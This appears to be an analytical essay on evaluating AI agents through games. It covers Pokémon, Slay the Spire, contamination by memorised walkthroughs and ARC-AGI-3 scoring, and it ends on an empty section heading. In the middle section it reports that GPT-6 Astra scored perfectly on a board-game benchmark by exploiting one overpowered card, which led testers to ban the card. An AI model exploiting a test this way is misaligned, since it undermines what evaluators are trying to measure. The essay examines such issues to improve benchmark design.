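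Practice is an equally important reason. PA-Agent learned from human battles and then from six rounds of battles between models, until human battles made up only 10% of its training data. Thirteen of the 16 qualifying places went to teams that built on networks the organisers had already trained on millions of battles and given away. The language models' training data included text about Pokémon, but nobody had trained them to win these battles.

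The winner of the race, Junik Bae, who entered as Heatz, combined both approaches. Bae first had a language model divide the route into small goals, each with code that checks whether the agent has reached it. The model then wrote a program for each goal and used the logs to correct programs that failed. Bae trained neural networks to imitate the working programs, then improved the networks by reinforcement learning. Compared with the programs, the finished networks found shorter routes, avoided unnecessary battles and moved through menus faster.

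A language model did much of the planning for the winning entry before the race. The contest measured only the final run, so Heatz could spend any amount of time writing, testing and training in advance, while Deepest's model had to reason during the run. The result shows that practised networks are faster on a known route. It doesn't show that they plan better than language models, because neither preparation time nor performance on an unknown route counted.

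Hamburg's networks also depended on preparation. They received a list of 38 milestones and places, with those already reached marked, which served as a memory and a reminder of what to do next. The team trained several small networks for different parts of the route and joined them for the race. Apart from basic navigation, little of what one network had learned carried over when the team tried to reuse it elsewhere.

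A general agent can use the same approach during a game if it can write its own programs, as the Gemini agents that beat Minecraft could. *AutoPILOT* lets short scripts and controllers keep playing live games while the model thinks, and *The World Won't Wait* recommends separating slow planning from fast execution in this way. An agent that writes such programs within the measured time shows more general ability than one that starts with networks already trained for the route.

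### When to keep the clock

Karten and colleagues justify the running clock by arguing that it reflects limits agents face in practice. A robot that needs ten seconds to notice a person in its path is useless, even if its next move would be sensible. *System1-Arena* (2026) notes that tests of web browsing, customer support and programming usually pause the environment while the model decides, and it adds a mode that restores each model's measured delay.

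But a model's speed also depends on who runs it and when. The same model may answer twice as fast on better hardware or at a quieter hour, which would improve its contest result without any change to the model. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) tries to remove this effect by counting each token as the same amount of game time for every model. This makes results easier to repeat, but it also treats small, fast models and large, slow ones as if they wrote tokens at the same speed, so a buyer can't use the results to judge which agent will react in time.

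Live and paused scores measure different things, so testers of action games should publish both for the same tasks, with the same prompts and images. VideoGameBench didn't quite do this. *The World Won't Wait* goes further by also running its tasks faster than normal. Scores at several speeds show how much delay an agent can tolerate, which is useful to someone whose own deadline matches none of the tested ones.

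In Pokémon, testers can easily report thinking time and playing time separately, without a second run. They only need a log of when each request went out and each answer came back. Deepest's time was about 124 minutes, and up to 106 of them may have been spent waiting for the model, but readers can't tell how many from the published total.

Even playing time depends on more than reaction speed. *SpeedrunBench* gave models the complete list of inputs from Claude Opus 5's run to the first badge in Pokémon Blue, and 200 attempts to edit it into a faster one. The models didn't have to react to anything, and the human record shows that there was plenty of time to save, but none of them shortened the run by more than 1%. Slow reactions can't explain why they failed to find a better route, though the task is hard for other reasons, since one bad edit can ruin everything after it and the models learned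 only how far each version got or how long it took.

A paused game is the better test of long-range planning, and the results should include the time taken as well as the score. Someone who leaves an agent to work on a report overnight won't mind whether each step takes four seconds or forty. A caller waiting on the phone for an answer will mind, so an agent for that job needs a test in which the clock keeps running.

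## Difficulty levels and repeated runs: Slay the Spire

A test can't rank models that all fail it. Every model scored zero on VideoGameBench's secret games, so the best may have been much better than the worst, but no one could tell from the scores. This is a *floor effect*. A *ceiling effect* is the same problem at the top, where every model wins and further improvement no longer changes the score. Language models can go from failing a test to solving it very quickly. James closed a text-adventure test after Claude Opus 5 solved it, and had no unsolved tests left (*My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*).

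Milestones help testers compare models that lose, because they separate a model that nearly wins from one that makes little progress. For models that win, testers can measure efficiency, as *SpeedrunBench* does by counting frames.

Testers can also make a game harder, but changes made after seeing the results are open to dispute. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts at Epoch AI's board-game test by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's page for one of the test's designers, *Benjamin Ou*. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that the group then banned the card because it let players skip much of the planning the test was meant to measure. But the best human player had used the same card, so the ban also removed a legitimate strategy. Using difficulty levels that existed before any model played the game avoids this dispute.

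### A tower with a ladder

Slay the Spire is a single-player card game set in a tower. The player starts each *run* with a weak deck and chooses a route through a branching map of fights, shops and other rooms, one per floor. In a fight, the player draws cards each turn and has limited energy to play them. After most victories, the player can choose a new card for the deck. A run has three main acts, each ending with a boss. If the player dies, the run ends. An early version of a sequel, Slay the Spire 2, came out in March 2026.

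The map, the enemies and the cards on offer change from run to run, so no walkthrough can list what is coming. A number called the *seed* determines all three, so testers can start two models under the same conditions by giving them the same seed.

After a first win, players can raise the difficulty. The original has 20 of these *Ascension* levels, according to slaythespire.info, and the sequel has ten. Each level keeps the earlier handicaps and adds another. Untapped.gg's *Slay the Spire 2 Ascensions Guide* lists the sequel's handicaps. At level 1, *elites*, which are stronger than normal enemies, appear more often. Level 3 cuts the gold that enemies and treasure chests drop by 25%, and level 5 starts every run with a curse. At level 10, the player has to beat two final bosses in a row.

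Testers can use this ladder to find a level where the models win some runs and lose others. Suppose one model wins 98% of its runs at the lowest level and another wins 99%. By the usual statistical standards, telling them apart reliably would take about 2,300 runs of each. If the same models won 40% and 60% at a harder level, about 100 runs of each would be enough.

At a level where nobody wins, testers can still score runs by milestones. *AgenticSTS* (2026), a test of language-model agents on the sequel, gives 100 points for a win. A lost run earns one point per floor reached, plus 52/3 (about 17) for each boss beaten. Park and colleagues scored the original game similarly in *Orak*.

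However, partial credit can rank a player who never wins above one who often does. Under the milestone score, a player who always dies to the final boss on floor 50 gets about 85 points per run, while one who wins half of all runs and dies on floor 10 in the others averages 55. *AgenticSTS* also reports win rates, which don't have this problem.

### Language models at the easiest and hardest settings

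Epoch AI tests language models on both games in a benchmark called SpireClimb. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Ou and Chen, 2026) reported the benchmark's first results in October. The best models won more than 90% of runs at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Ou and Chen write that leading models could barely beat the game only months earlier.

Scores on the easiest setting have therefore risen from near the lowest possible to near the highest within months. If Epoch AI had tested only that setting, it would already need a new test to compare the best models. On the hardest setting, most of the score range is still above what the best models have reached.

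*AlphaDefect* (Chen, Yu and Komiyama, 2026) reports that the best models won up to 35% of runs at the highest difficulty in *Slay the Spire 2*, more than typical players do. Human players who uploaded their runs to a community site won 11% to 20% at that level, depending on the character and version. In the original game, language models play about as well as the average player and far worse than experts.

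Another paper from October 2026 looked at how GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.1 and other models lose when playing Slay the Spire at its highest difficulty. The models had particular trouble in the second half of a run and died from playing too safely, according to a Japanese news article (Fujiwara, 2026, *『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究*).

*Analysis of Uncertainty in Procedural Maps in Slay the Spire* (2025) notes that harder fights often bring better rewards. Avoiding them can therefore lower a player's chance of winning the run. Suppose an elite fight carries a 5% risk of death, and its reward would raise the chance of winning the rest of the run from 20% to 30%. A player who takes the fight wins 28.5% of runs (0.95 × 30%), while one who avoids it wins 20%. A player thinking only about the next few floors would still avoid it. Choosing cards involves a similar trade-off. Chen,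 Yu and Komiyama explain that taking more cards helps a player survive early on but often hurts later, because the final bosses require a deck whose damage keeps growing during the fight.

Losing late doesn't prove that a model was too cautious, because the end of the game is hardest for everyone. Even for the networks that Chen, Yu and Komiyama trained specially for the sequel, 47% to 68% of losses came at the last two bosses. A better test would be to have a model play the same seeds twice, once with an instruction to fight more elites, and compare the number of wins.

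Pokémon would barely reveal this weakness, because a cautious player can train against weak opponents for as long as necessary and lose only time. In Slay the Spire, fights are limited and death ends the run, so the player has to take some risks early to have a chance later.

### Four wins in twenty

Luck plays a large part in any single run, because the cards a player happens to get can make a good player lose or help a poor one win. Testers therefore need many runs to judge an agent's skill, usually more than one would expect.

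Suppose a model wins 4 of 20 runs. Its measured win rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval goes from roughly 6% to 44%, so the model may rarely win at this level or may win nearly half the time. The limits are the lowest and highest true win rates that could plausibly have produced the result. A model with a true win rate of 6% would win four or more of 20 runs about one time in forty, and a model with a true win rate of 44% would win four or fewer about as rarely. With 40 wins in 200 runs, the interval shrinks to about 15% to 26%, which is still about a third of its original width despite ten times as many runs.

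"Up to" figures need extra caution because they describe only the best result among several models. If ten models each had a true win rate of 15% and played 20 runs, the highest observed win rate would be 25% or more about five times in six.

A small sample is enough when the difference is very large. When Chen, Yu and Komiyama loaded one of their networks, a fault erased what it had learned about individual cards and relics (items with permanent effects). The network won 11 of 28 runs with the fault and 117 of 151 after they fixed it. The intervals for the two win rates are 24% to 58% and 70% to 83%, so luck is a poor explanation for the difference.

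Smaller differences are much harder to establish, even when both players get the same seeds. Chen and Xie (2026), in *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts*, compared their network with Spire Mentor, a program that searches ahead. Both played the same 400 seeds at the top difficulty with one character, the Ironclad. Spire Mentor won 67 and the network won 53. They had the same result on 326 seeds, which therefore don't help show which is better. Of the remaining 74, Spire Mentor alone won 44 and the network alone won 30. Two equally good players would differ by at least this much about 13% of the time, so even 400 runs each were not enough to establish which was better.

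Nobody is likely to run a language model through all of Pokémon 400 times, but runs of Slay the Spire are much shorter. A complete run of Slay the Spire 2 takes about 800 decisions with one of the characters, so the 6,470 actions in GPT-5's playthrough of Pokémon Red would cover eight complete runs. Lost runs often end sooner. Human runs can be short too. A win at the top difficulty level recorded in baalorlord.tv's *Ironclad victory!* took 57 minutes, compared with about 26 hours for Pokémon.

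Testers also learn less from repeated runs of Pokémon than from repeated runs of Slay the Spire, because Mt. Moon is the same in every playthrough. A model that finds its way through ten times may only be good at that cave. In ten runs of Slay the Spire, it faces ten different maps and sets of rewards.

This convenience also makes the game a weaker test of memory. A player can look up the deck, the relics and the map at any time, and doesn't need to remember a locked door seen 10,000 actions ago. A good score in Slay the Spire is better evidence of good decisions under risk than of the ability to keep track of a task for days.

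### How high the ceiling is

A win rate of 20% would be impressive if nobody could win more than 25%. A specialist system has shown that the limit is much higher, at least for one character. 8e9f, in *Amber Eye*, describes a program that won 90 of 100 runs of the original as the Ironclad, at the highest difficulty and with the Heart, an additional final boss. The interval for its true win rate is about 82% to 95%. (The program also won 19 runs in a row, but ten losses scattered at random among 100 runs will usually leave a streak at least that long.)

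Amber Eye does not know the seed, so it can't see which cards are coming. It started with almost no knowledge of the rules and learned by playing about 13.8 million games in a month on a desktop computer. A person taking 57 minutes a game would need about 1,500 years to play that many without a break. During the 100 test runs, Amber Eye examined 262,000 positions per move and took 30 to 60 minutes per game.

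Its record puts a lower limit on what good play can achieve, but doesn't show whether the ten lost runs were winnable. forgottenarbiter's *Is Every Game of Slay the Spire Winnable?* separates the question of whether a perfect player who knows only what the game shows could win every time from the question of whether every seed has some sequence of decisions that leads to a win. Every seed could be winnable even if no such player could win them all, because the winning sequence may involve choices that look foolish to anyone who can't see the future.

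*AlphaDefect* shows how large this difference can be in the sequel. The researchers took 241 runs that one of their networks had lost at the last two bosses and replayed them from just before those fights with new random outcomes. The network won 98 of them, about two fifths. A program that knew the new outcomes in advance won 191. A player without that knowledge could close some of the gap by playing better, but nobody knows how much.

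The table compares win rates at the top difficulty. The versions, characters and harnesses differ, so only large gaps mean much.

| Player | Game | Runs won |
|---|---|---|
| Best language models | Slay the Spire | up to 20% |
| Amber Eye, one character | Slay the Spire | 90% |
| Human players who uploaded their runs | Slay the Spire 2 | 11–20% |
| Chen and Xie's networks, average of five characters | Slay the Spire 2 | 8% |
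| Best language models | Slay the Spire 2 | up to 35% |
| AlphaDefect's networks, without search | Slay the Spire 2 | 62–77% |

Training on the game did not guarantee a lead over general models. Chen and Xie's networks trained for more than a billion decisions per character, yet the best language models won far more often on the same version of the sequel. AlphaDefect, which used a separate network for each character and trained for 1.3 to 6.7 billion decisions, pulled well ahead in December 2026.

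Amber Eye's success does not show whether a general agent could play as well without such practice. Amber Eye plays only the Ironclad, and there is no evidence that it can do anything else. It also chooses moves using a search far larger than a language model could write out. A language model allowed to write its own search program might close much of the gap, but its score would then partly measure its programming ability.

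### Whose difficulty?

Game designers tune difficulty levels for people. In April 2026 patch notes, reprinted in OP.GG's *Beta Patch Notes* (2026), the sequel's developers called the base difficulty "quite hard" and said they were continuously adjusting it. They wanted a win at the highest level to be a monumental achievement for a fraction of players. A model's score on the "easiest setting" can therefore go up because the developers made that setting easier, and a score for the sequel is hard to interpret without the version number.

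Even small rule changes may affect win rates. Spire Mentor's developer reported an average win rate of 14.0% at the top difficulty level. When Chen and Xie ran the program in their own version of the game, it won 8.8% of its runs. They point out that the original measurements came from an older version, which still gave the player a reward between the two final bosses. The seeds also differed, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the missing reward.

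Some evidence suggests that what is harder for people also tends to be harder for models. In *LLMs May Not Be Human-Level Players, But They Can Be Testers*, Xiao and Yang (2024) had language models play Slay the Spire and the word game Wordle. They concluded that models could help designers measure difficulty, even though the models might play worse than the average person. A fight that is harder for people can also be harder for a model, even if it is not equally hard for both.

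In other games, too, difficulty for people can differ greatly from difficulty for models. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra won NetHack, a dungeon game that the models in *BALROG* had come nowhere near solving. Kenny (2026), who set up the attempt and describes it in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, has never won the game. Astra won on its third try, with a harness it had built itself, helper code for the tedious parts and access to the game's source code. Yet models often miss things in Pokémon that a child would notice. A ranking by human difficulty would probably have put NetHack far above Pokémon Red, but Fable 5's announced win in FireRed and Astra's win in NetHack were less than four months apart.

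The Ascension levels could mislead in the same way, because each adds a different kind of handicap. Less gold makes shopping decisions harder, while a second final boss requires a stronger deck and more health in reserve. A model that is good at arithmetic but too cautious might do almost as well with less gold but much worse with a second boss. *AgenticSTS* treats the levels as an ordinal scale, which means they are ordered but the steps between them needn't be equal. Climbing from level 2 to level 4 may not be as much progress as climbing from 8 to 10, and the largest step for people may not be the largest for a model.

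Testers can check whether the difficulty levels are a good scale for AI models by having each model play many runs at every level, then switching on the handicaps one at a time. If a model's win rate barely drops between two levels that people find very different, the levels are a poor scale for that model. Human results at the same levels are still useful, because they show whether a 20% win rate is typical of a beginner or an expert.

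## Familiar and unfamiliar Pokémon games: the effect of memorised walkthroughs

The towns, caves and errands in a Pokémon game are the same in every playthrough, unlike the maps in Slay the Spire. Fans have published step-by-step guides to Pokémon games for decades, and language models learn from text collected across the internet, so their training data almost certainly includes many of these guides. Researchers call it *contamination* when training data reveals a test's content. A model that remembers the way to the first gym gets the same score as one that works it out, but its score is little evidence that it could find its way somewhere new.

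### What models know before the first button press

*GameBoyWorlds* includes a quiz that measures this knowledge without any play, with 100 short questions about each of four games. Red and Crystal are official games, while Brown and Prism are *ROM hacks*, fan-made modifications of existing games with changed maps, story or rules. Brown runs on Red's engine and looks like Red, but all its towns, routes and dungeons are new. The models answered each question separately, without searching the web.

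| Game | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemma 4 31B | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red (official) | 97% | 100% | 60% | 92% |
| Crystal (official) | 93% | 100% | 61% | 94% |
| Brown (hack) | 8% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Prism (hack) | 16% | 29% | 16% | 15% |

Claude Opus 5 beat the much smaller Gemma by more than 34 points on the official games, but the two tied at 12% on the hacks. Ranking models by their progress in Pokémon Red may therefore partly measure how well they remember the game.

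Some of the questions can be answered without a guide. For example, one question about Crystal is which move lets the player cross water, and the answer, Surf, is the same in most Pokémon games. Some correct answers about the hacks may also come from general knowledge of Pokémon. The researchers didn't match the four sets of questions for difficulty either, but that could hardly explain gaps of 48 to 83 points.

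The researchers then had an agent running on Gemini 3.6 Flash play the games. On the first frame of Red, it planned to make Professor Oak appear by trying to walk out of Pallet Town. Within 100 rounds it had chosen a Pokémon, beaten its rival and collected the parcel. In Brown, the same agent visited houses in the first town but never left it or got a Pokémon. Crystal and Prism produced a similar contrast.

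But Brown's opening is also harder to guess. In Red, Oak stops the player at the edge of the first town, while in Brown the player has to walk to the next town to meet the professor. A person who had never heard of either game would probably also take longer in Brown.

Knowing the answers doesn't guarantee good play. The agent in Red knew about the parcel errand but failed to finish it because it forgot that it already had a Pokémon. *FlashAdventure* (2025) found a similar gap between knowledge and performance in adventure games. Claude 3.7 Sonnet played better than GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o showed signs of contamination on three of ten questions about the games and Claude showed none.

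### Fable 5 recites the plot

The clearest record of a model using a remembered guide comes from Hu's FireRed run with Claude Fable 5. The model won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40, and Hu then read its reasoning.

According to *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, Fable 5 had just picked Bulbasaur at turn 78 when it predicted in a note that its rival would take Charmander and challenge it. In the same note, it named "Oak's Parcel" 141 turns early. On Route 3, the model recognised an ordinary trainer by his line about shorts and tried to recall his team. Although the game was in Chinese, the model used the English place names in its notes and reasoning, including "Viridian" 304 times.

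Under the heading "CRITICAL RULE" in the prompt, Hu had told the model not to rely on memorised knowledge of Pokémon and to trust only the screen and its notes. Hu argues that no prompt can stop a model from using memorised knowledge, since it can't read a screen without using what it has learned. Fable 5 arguably followed the rule as worded, because it waited for the screen to confirm what it remembered.

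The note about the parcel proves that Fable 5 knew the plot in advance, but not how many turns that knowledge saved. The clerk hands the parcel to any player who walks into the shop, so a newcomer exploring the town would soon get it too. Fable 5 also seems to have remembered errands much better than directions, since it took about 700 turns to get from the last trainer in Viridian Forest to Pewter City even though maps of the forest are all over the internet.

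On 7 August 2026, Fable 5 played Pokémon Sapphire, which is set in a different region, Hoenn. Hu reports in *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* that the model earned its first badge at about turn 1,110, at a cost of $50.23. The model again wrote down events before they happened. Before entering a forest, it predicted a fight with a member of a criminal gang and a scene with a researcher. Throughout the run, it mistook the game for Ruby, a sister game with a different gang, and hedged on the gang's name by writing "Team Aqua/Magma".

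Sapphire wasn't necessarily easier for Fable 5, because Hu had changed the harness. The FireRed prompt listed what the notes should contain and advised sending one to five button presses at a time. For Sapphire, Hu let the model organise its own notes and dropped the advice about presses. The model then averaged 4.26 presses per turn, up from 3.34. It won the first badge with 38% fewer turns than in FireRed, but if those averages held over that part of the game, it used only about 21% fewer presses. Roughly half of the apparent improvement would then come from making more presses per turn.

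Hu suspected that Anthropic might have trained Fable 5 specially on Pokémon, and proposed quizzing models from several companies to check. *GameBoyWorlds* gave a similar quiz to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all scored at least 92% on both official games, so a model can evidently know a lot about Pokémon without special training. However, the quiz didn't include Fable 5, and a quiz about facts may not detect training in actual play.

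### Less familiar games

Hu also tried Fable 5 on Crystal, where it never got across Route 29, the first road in the game, in 763 turns over three attempts from the beginning. It correctly identified the ledges there as one-way, tried the gaps one by one and noted which had failed. Hu's explanation is that the model recalls Crystal's region only in outline but FireRed's scene by scene.

The quiz makes that explanation doubtful. Claude Opus 5 did almost as well on Crystal as on Red, and if Fable 5 also knows the two games about equally well, it didn't fail for lack of remembered facts. It knew it had to go west to Cherrygrove City but couldn't find the path. The attempts averaged only about 250 turns, fewer than it later took to get out of Viridian Forest in FireRed. Crystal was also made for an older console with a smaller screen, which may have made the gaps harder to see.

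About a month after the FireRed run, Hu tested the model on a game meant to be completely new to it. *The Brave Wanderer* describes a run of Pokémon Team Rocket Edition, a ROM hack of FireRed in which the player joins the criminals. Hu dates the hack's release to January 2026 and says it is essentially absent from the model's training data. The table compares the hack with the two official games that Fable 5 played for 2,000 turns.

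| | FireRed | Sapphire | Team Rocket hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress at turn 2,000 | One badge, on Route 3 | One badge, facing the second gym leader | Middle of the first mission |
| Equivalent human play, by Hu's estimate | 2.5–3 hours | – | 40–60 minutes |
| Time taken | 6 h 45 min | 7 h 11 min | 8 h 43 min |
| Cost | $73.50 | $93.87 | $113.44 |
| Tokens written | 513,000 | about 687,000 | 921,000 |
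| Uses of the word "blocked" | 264 | – | 905 |
| Repeated frames | 8% | – | 11% |

Hu concludes that the model wandered without a memorised guide to follow, making about a third as much progress and hitting obstacles 3.4 times as often.

### Does the comparison support that?

Each game had only one full run, and one accident can use up much of the 2,000-turn limit. On 24 July, Hu ran another model, Kimi K3, on FireRed with the same harness and limit as Fable 5. Hu's *Further Optimizing the Vision-Only Harness* reports that K3 noted it had delivered the parcel, then lost that line 16 minutes later when it rewrote its notes. It went back to repeat the errand and wasted about 470 turns, nearly a quarter of the run. The next day, with the new instructions for notes, K3 crossed off the same errand and moved on.

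K3 ended the first of those runs in Viridian Forest, about where Fable 5 was by turn 700. *Kimi K3 Plays Pokémon FireRed with Vision Alone* says that K3 knew the outline of the story, including the parcel, but not the map. It helps the comparison that both models played the same game. But K3 may be worse at reading screens or keeping notes, and the lost line in its notes had nothing to do with how well it remembered the guide.

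The measure of progress in the hack is also rough. Hu estimates that the FireRed run covered 2.5 to 4.5 times as much human playing time as the hack run, but nobody timed people playing either section. Hu also gives a tenfold gap, because the model finished about 10% of FireRed's main story and 1% of the hack. That figure is misleading because the hack is several times as long, so any player would have finished a smaller share of it in an hour.

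The count of obstacles depends on how much the model writes. Fable 5 wrote 80% more text in the hack than in FireRed, so it had more chances to use the word "blocked". It used the word 3.4 times as often overall, but only 1.9 times as often per thousand tokens. Repeated conversations rose from 6 to 34, but Hu counted these from the model's text too, and some were deliberate. The share of repeated frames, which is measured from the images, rose only from 8% to 11%. The model clearly made less progress in the hack, but it may not have walked into walls much more often.

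Hu says the harness was the same in the hack and in FireRed. But the instructions for notes changed in late July, before the hack run, and Hu doesn't say which version the run used. If it was the newer one, Sapphire is the better comparison. The hack cost 21% more than Sapphire and 54% more than FireRed, and the model wrote 34% more text than in Sapphire and 80% more than in FireRed. The difference in progress is even larger with Sapphire as the comparison, because Fable 5 got further in Sapphire than in FireRed.

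It's also uncertain how new the hack was to the model. *Pokémon Team Rocket Edition* (2026), a thread on the fan forum PokéCommunity about what appears to be the same hack, lists a release from April 2025. The hack's maker, Dragonsden, describes the same opening there, in which the player starts as a recruit in the Five Island warehouse. January 2026 may therefore be the date of a later version. Hu could have used a few dozen questions to test Fable 5's knowledge of the hack, as *GameBoyWorlds* did for Brown and Prism. The warehouse also appears in the original FireRed, and Fable 5 recalled that it had doors with passwords.

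The biggest problem, as Hu acknowledges, is that the hack's warehouse is a much harder maze than Pallet Town. The maze must account for some of the lost progress, but these runs can't show how much.

### A map that contradicts the guide

Hu plans to separate the two by having Fable 5 play a version of FireRed with the same graphics, rules and story but a shuffled map. Hu appears not to have published this experiment yet.

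Shuffling could make the map harder, so the experiment would need players who don't know either version. Suppose people who have never played Pokémon need 1.5 times as many actions on the shuffled map, and the model needs three times as many. The harder map would account for a factor of 1.5, and the model's memory would account for the remaining factor of two. A simpler option is to mirror the map from left to right. Every distance and obstacle would stay the same, so a newcomer should find both versions equally hard, but the remembered directions would be wrong. However, a model might notice the mirroring and reverse the directions it remembers.

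Even then, the experiment would exaggerate how much a guide helps, because a model on a shuffled map loses correct memories and may also act on wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro acted on a wrong memory when it searched Pokémon Blue for an item that exists only in the remakes. A third version, with the shuffled map plus new names and graphics, would make the model less likely to recall FireRed. Comparing the two shuffled versions would then show how much harm the wrong memories do, as long as the new graphics are no harder to read.

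Five runs of 2,000 turns on each of the three versions would cost roughly $1,100 to $1,700 at Hu's prices, which is a lot for a hobbyist but very little for an AI company.

Changing only the names and appearance takes less work, but it may not hide the game. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), models played simple games such as tic-tac-toe and Nim under rewritten rules that left the possible moves and outcomes unchanged. Each model played 100 games per version. The rewriting made little difference overall, which suggests the models weren't just reciting known positions. But they often recognised the game from its rules, and could then have used remembered strategies. *TextAtari* (2025) compares ordinary and obscured descriptions of Atari games for a similar reason. A shuffled map is a stronger test because recognising FireRed wouldn't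 help the model find the next town.

### A game too new for guides

A newly released game is unfamiliar for a short time, even if nobody modifies it. When Slay the Spire 2 came out in March 2026, a blogger who works on AI for physics spent $100 having Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 play it (*Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2*). A program gave the models everything visible on the screen as text, so poor vision couldn't interfere, and they could keep notes from one run to the next.

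Much carried over from the first game, including the basic rules of combat, deck-building and one of the characters, the Ironclad. The Necrobinder, a new character, has a skeletal companion, Osty, who absorbs damage and strengthens one of her attacks, so a player should build up Osty's health. The models received text explaining this every turn, but over four runs they never understood it and never beat the first boss.

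Opus 4.6 got much further with the Ironclad, beating the first act and most of the second. It then met a boss that was new to the series. A timer counted down from four, and the description hinted that something would happen at zero. The model had cards that would delay this, but it chose to wait and see what happened, and its character died four turns later.

This looks like strong evidence that Claude depended on what it knew from the first game, but the Necrobinder may also be a harder character. The networks in *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* learned the game by playing it, without guides. They won 89.8% of runs with the Ironclad and 72.7% with the Necrobinder at the lowest difficulty, and 15.6% and 1.6% at the highest. The Ironclad's network had more training, which may explain part of the difference. Still, some of Claude's trouble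 probably came from the character rather than the lack of guides.

Familiarity with the first game also hurt Claude's play. Claude repeatedly refused new cards to keep its deck small, even in the first act, where doing so is fatal.

An experiment like this can't stay new for long, because players soon write guides. Epoch AI's SpireClimb now gives models access to the sequel's wiki. Chen and Xie had GPT-6 Astra play 11 runs at the highest difficulty through an interface without the wiki, and it won none. That isn't enough to show the wiki matters, since a model that wins 20% of its runs would lose 11 in a row about 9% of the time.

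Testers could still use the sequel to check whether guides matter by comparing how models trained before and after its release play the same two characters. If guides do matter, the later models should improve on the earlier ones more with the Necrobinder than with the Ironclad.

### Which knowledge should count

People also bring prior knowledge to a game. Anyone who has played one Pokémon game knows how to heal a team, that water beats fire, and that the next badge is probably in the next town. Background knowledge is a large part of being good at a job, and an employer interviewing an accountant expects them to know the tax rules. A model that remembers documentation and can act on it is useful for work that is as well documented online as Pokémon Red.

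An agent can use the fact that water beats fire in almost any Pokémon game, but knowing that a clerk in Viridian City has a parcel helps only in Red and its close relatives. A test of how well an agent copes with unfamiliar situations should let it use general conventions while making memorised routes useless. ROM hacks and shuffled maps roughly meet both requirements.

Fable 5 kept its general knowledge in the Team Rocket hack. It could fight, catch Pokémon and use the menus. When another recruit beat it, it wrote a plan for the rematch and won. It mostly had trouble with places. At turn 456, it described the healing station in the middle of town while standing in front of it, then walked on. At turn 1,570, it had a quest to go to that station but went back to the Rocket base. At turn 1,968, it was still guessing where the station was.

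In Viridian City, the model might have remembered the station's location from a guide, and nobody would have noticed that its notes were incomplete. A familiar map can therefore hide poor note-keeping, a weakness that long games are supposed to reveal.

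## Games models have not seen, and learning by playing them

Testers can rule out memorised guides by using games that nobody has written about. Playing a new game well takes two abilities: working out the rules and the goal quickly, and improving with practice. Suppose one agent scores 12 points every time it plays, while another starts at 4 and reaches 16 by its tenth game. The first would score higher in a single-game test, but an employer who plans to keep an agent for a year may want the second. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, tests how well agents work out a game at first sight, while EBR-bench, Epoch AI's test based on the board game Earthborne Rangers, tests whether they improve with practice.

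### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by Mike Knoop and the AI researcher François Chollet, released the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026. The foundation's own studio made its 135 games. On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and presses a key, clicks on a cell or undoes the last move. Nothing changes until the player acts. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. From its prompt, a model learns only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to reply. The player therefore has to discover the goal as well as how to reach it, whereas a Pokémon player already knows that badges are worth having.

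According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games require only basic ideas, such as that objects persist, that things fall, and that some things pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers, familiar pictures or conventions such as green for "go". Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned. To keep the games different, the developers checked whether one program could solve two of them in at most half the combined length of two separate programs. If so, the games were probably too similar.

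The foundation published 25 of the games and kept 110 hidden. It tests companies' models on 55 of the hidden games and uses the other 55 for a yearly contest. The hidden games are harder than the public ones, and most of their rules are different.

About ten members of the public usually tried each game, at a test centre in San Francisco. They had one attempt each and got the same information as the models. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one. Most attempts at the public games still failed. The figures in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 finished games in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried another did.

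### Scoring an attempt

An agent's score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it needs. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* divides this baseline by the agent's number of actions and squares the result, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit. Matching the baseline earns 1, and the most a level can earn is 1.15. The equation in the technical report would allow about 1.32, but the report's text also gives 1.15 as the limit. Levels are weighted by their number, so later levels count for more.

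Here is how an invented agent would score on a game with five levels.

| Level and weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 (1.56 before the cap) |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 50 | did not finish | 0 |

The weighted sum is 1 × 1.15 + 2 × 1.00 + 3 × 0.56 + 4 × 0.25, or about 5.84. Dividing it by the sum of the weights, 15, gives a score of 39%, although the agent completed 80% of the levels. Even with perfect efficiency, it couldn't have scored more than 10/15, or 67%, without finishing the last level. The overall result is the average score over all games.

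A low score can therefore come from slow play or from getting stuck. ARC Prize stops an agent on a level once it has used five times the baseline number of actions. An agent that finishes every level just within that limit scores 4%. One that matches the baseline on the first of six levels and then gets stuck scores 4.8%.

The baseline is also stricter than it sounds, because people who gave up on a level don't count towards it. OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. By that estimate, a model that scored 48% would be doing about as well as the average tester, even though its score looks less than halfway to human level.

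### From under 1% to 100%

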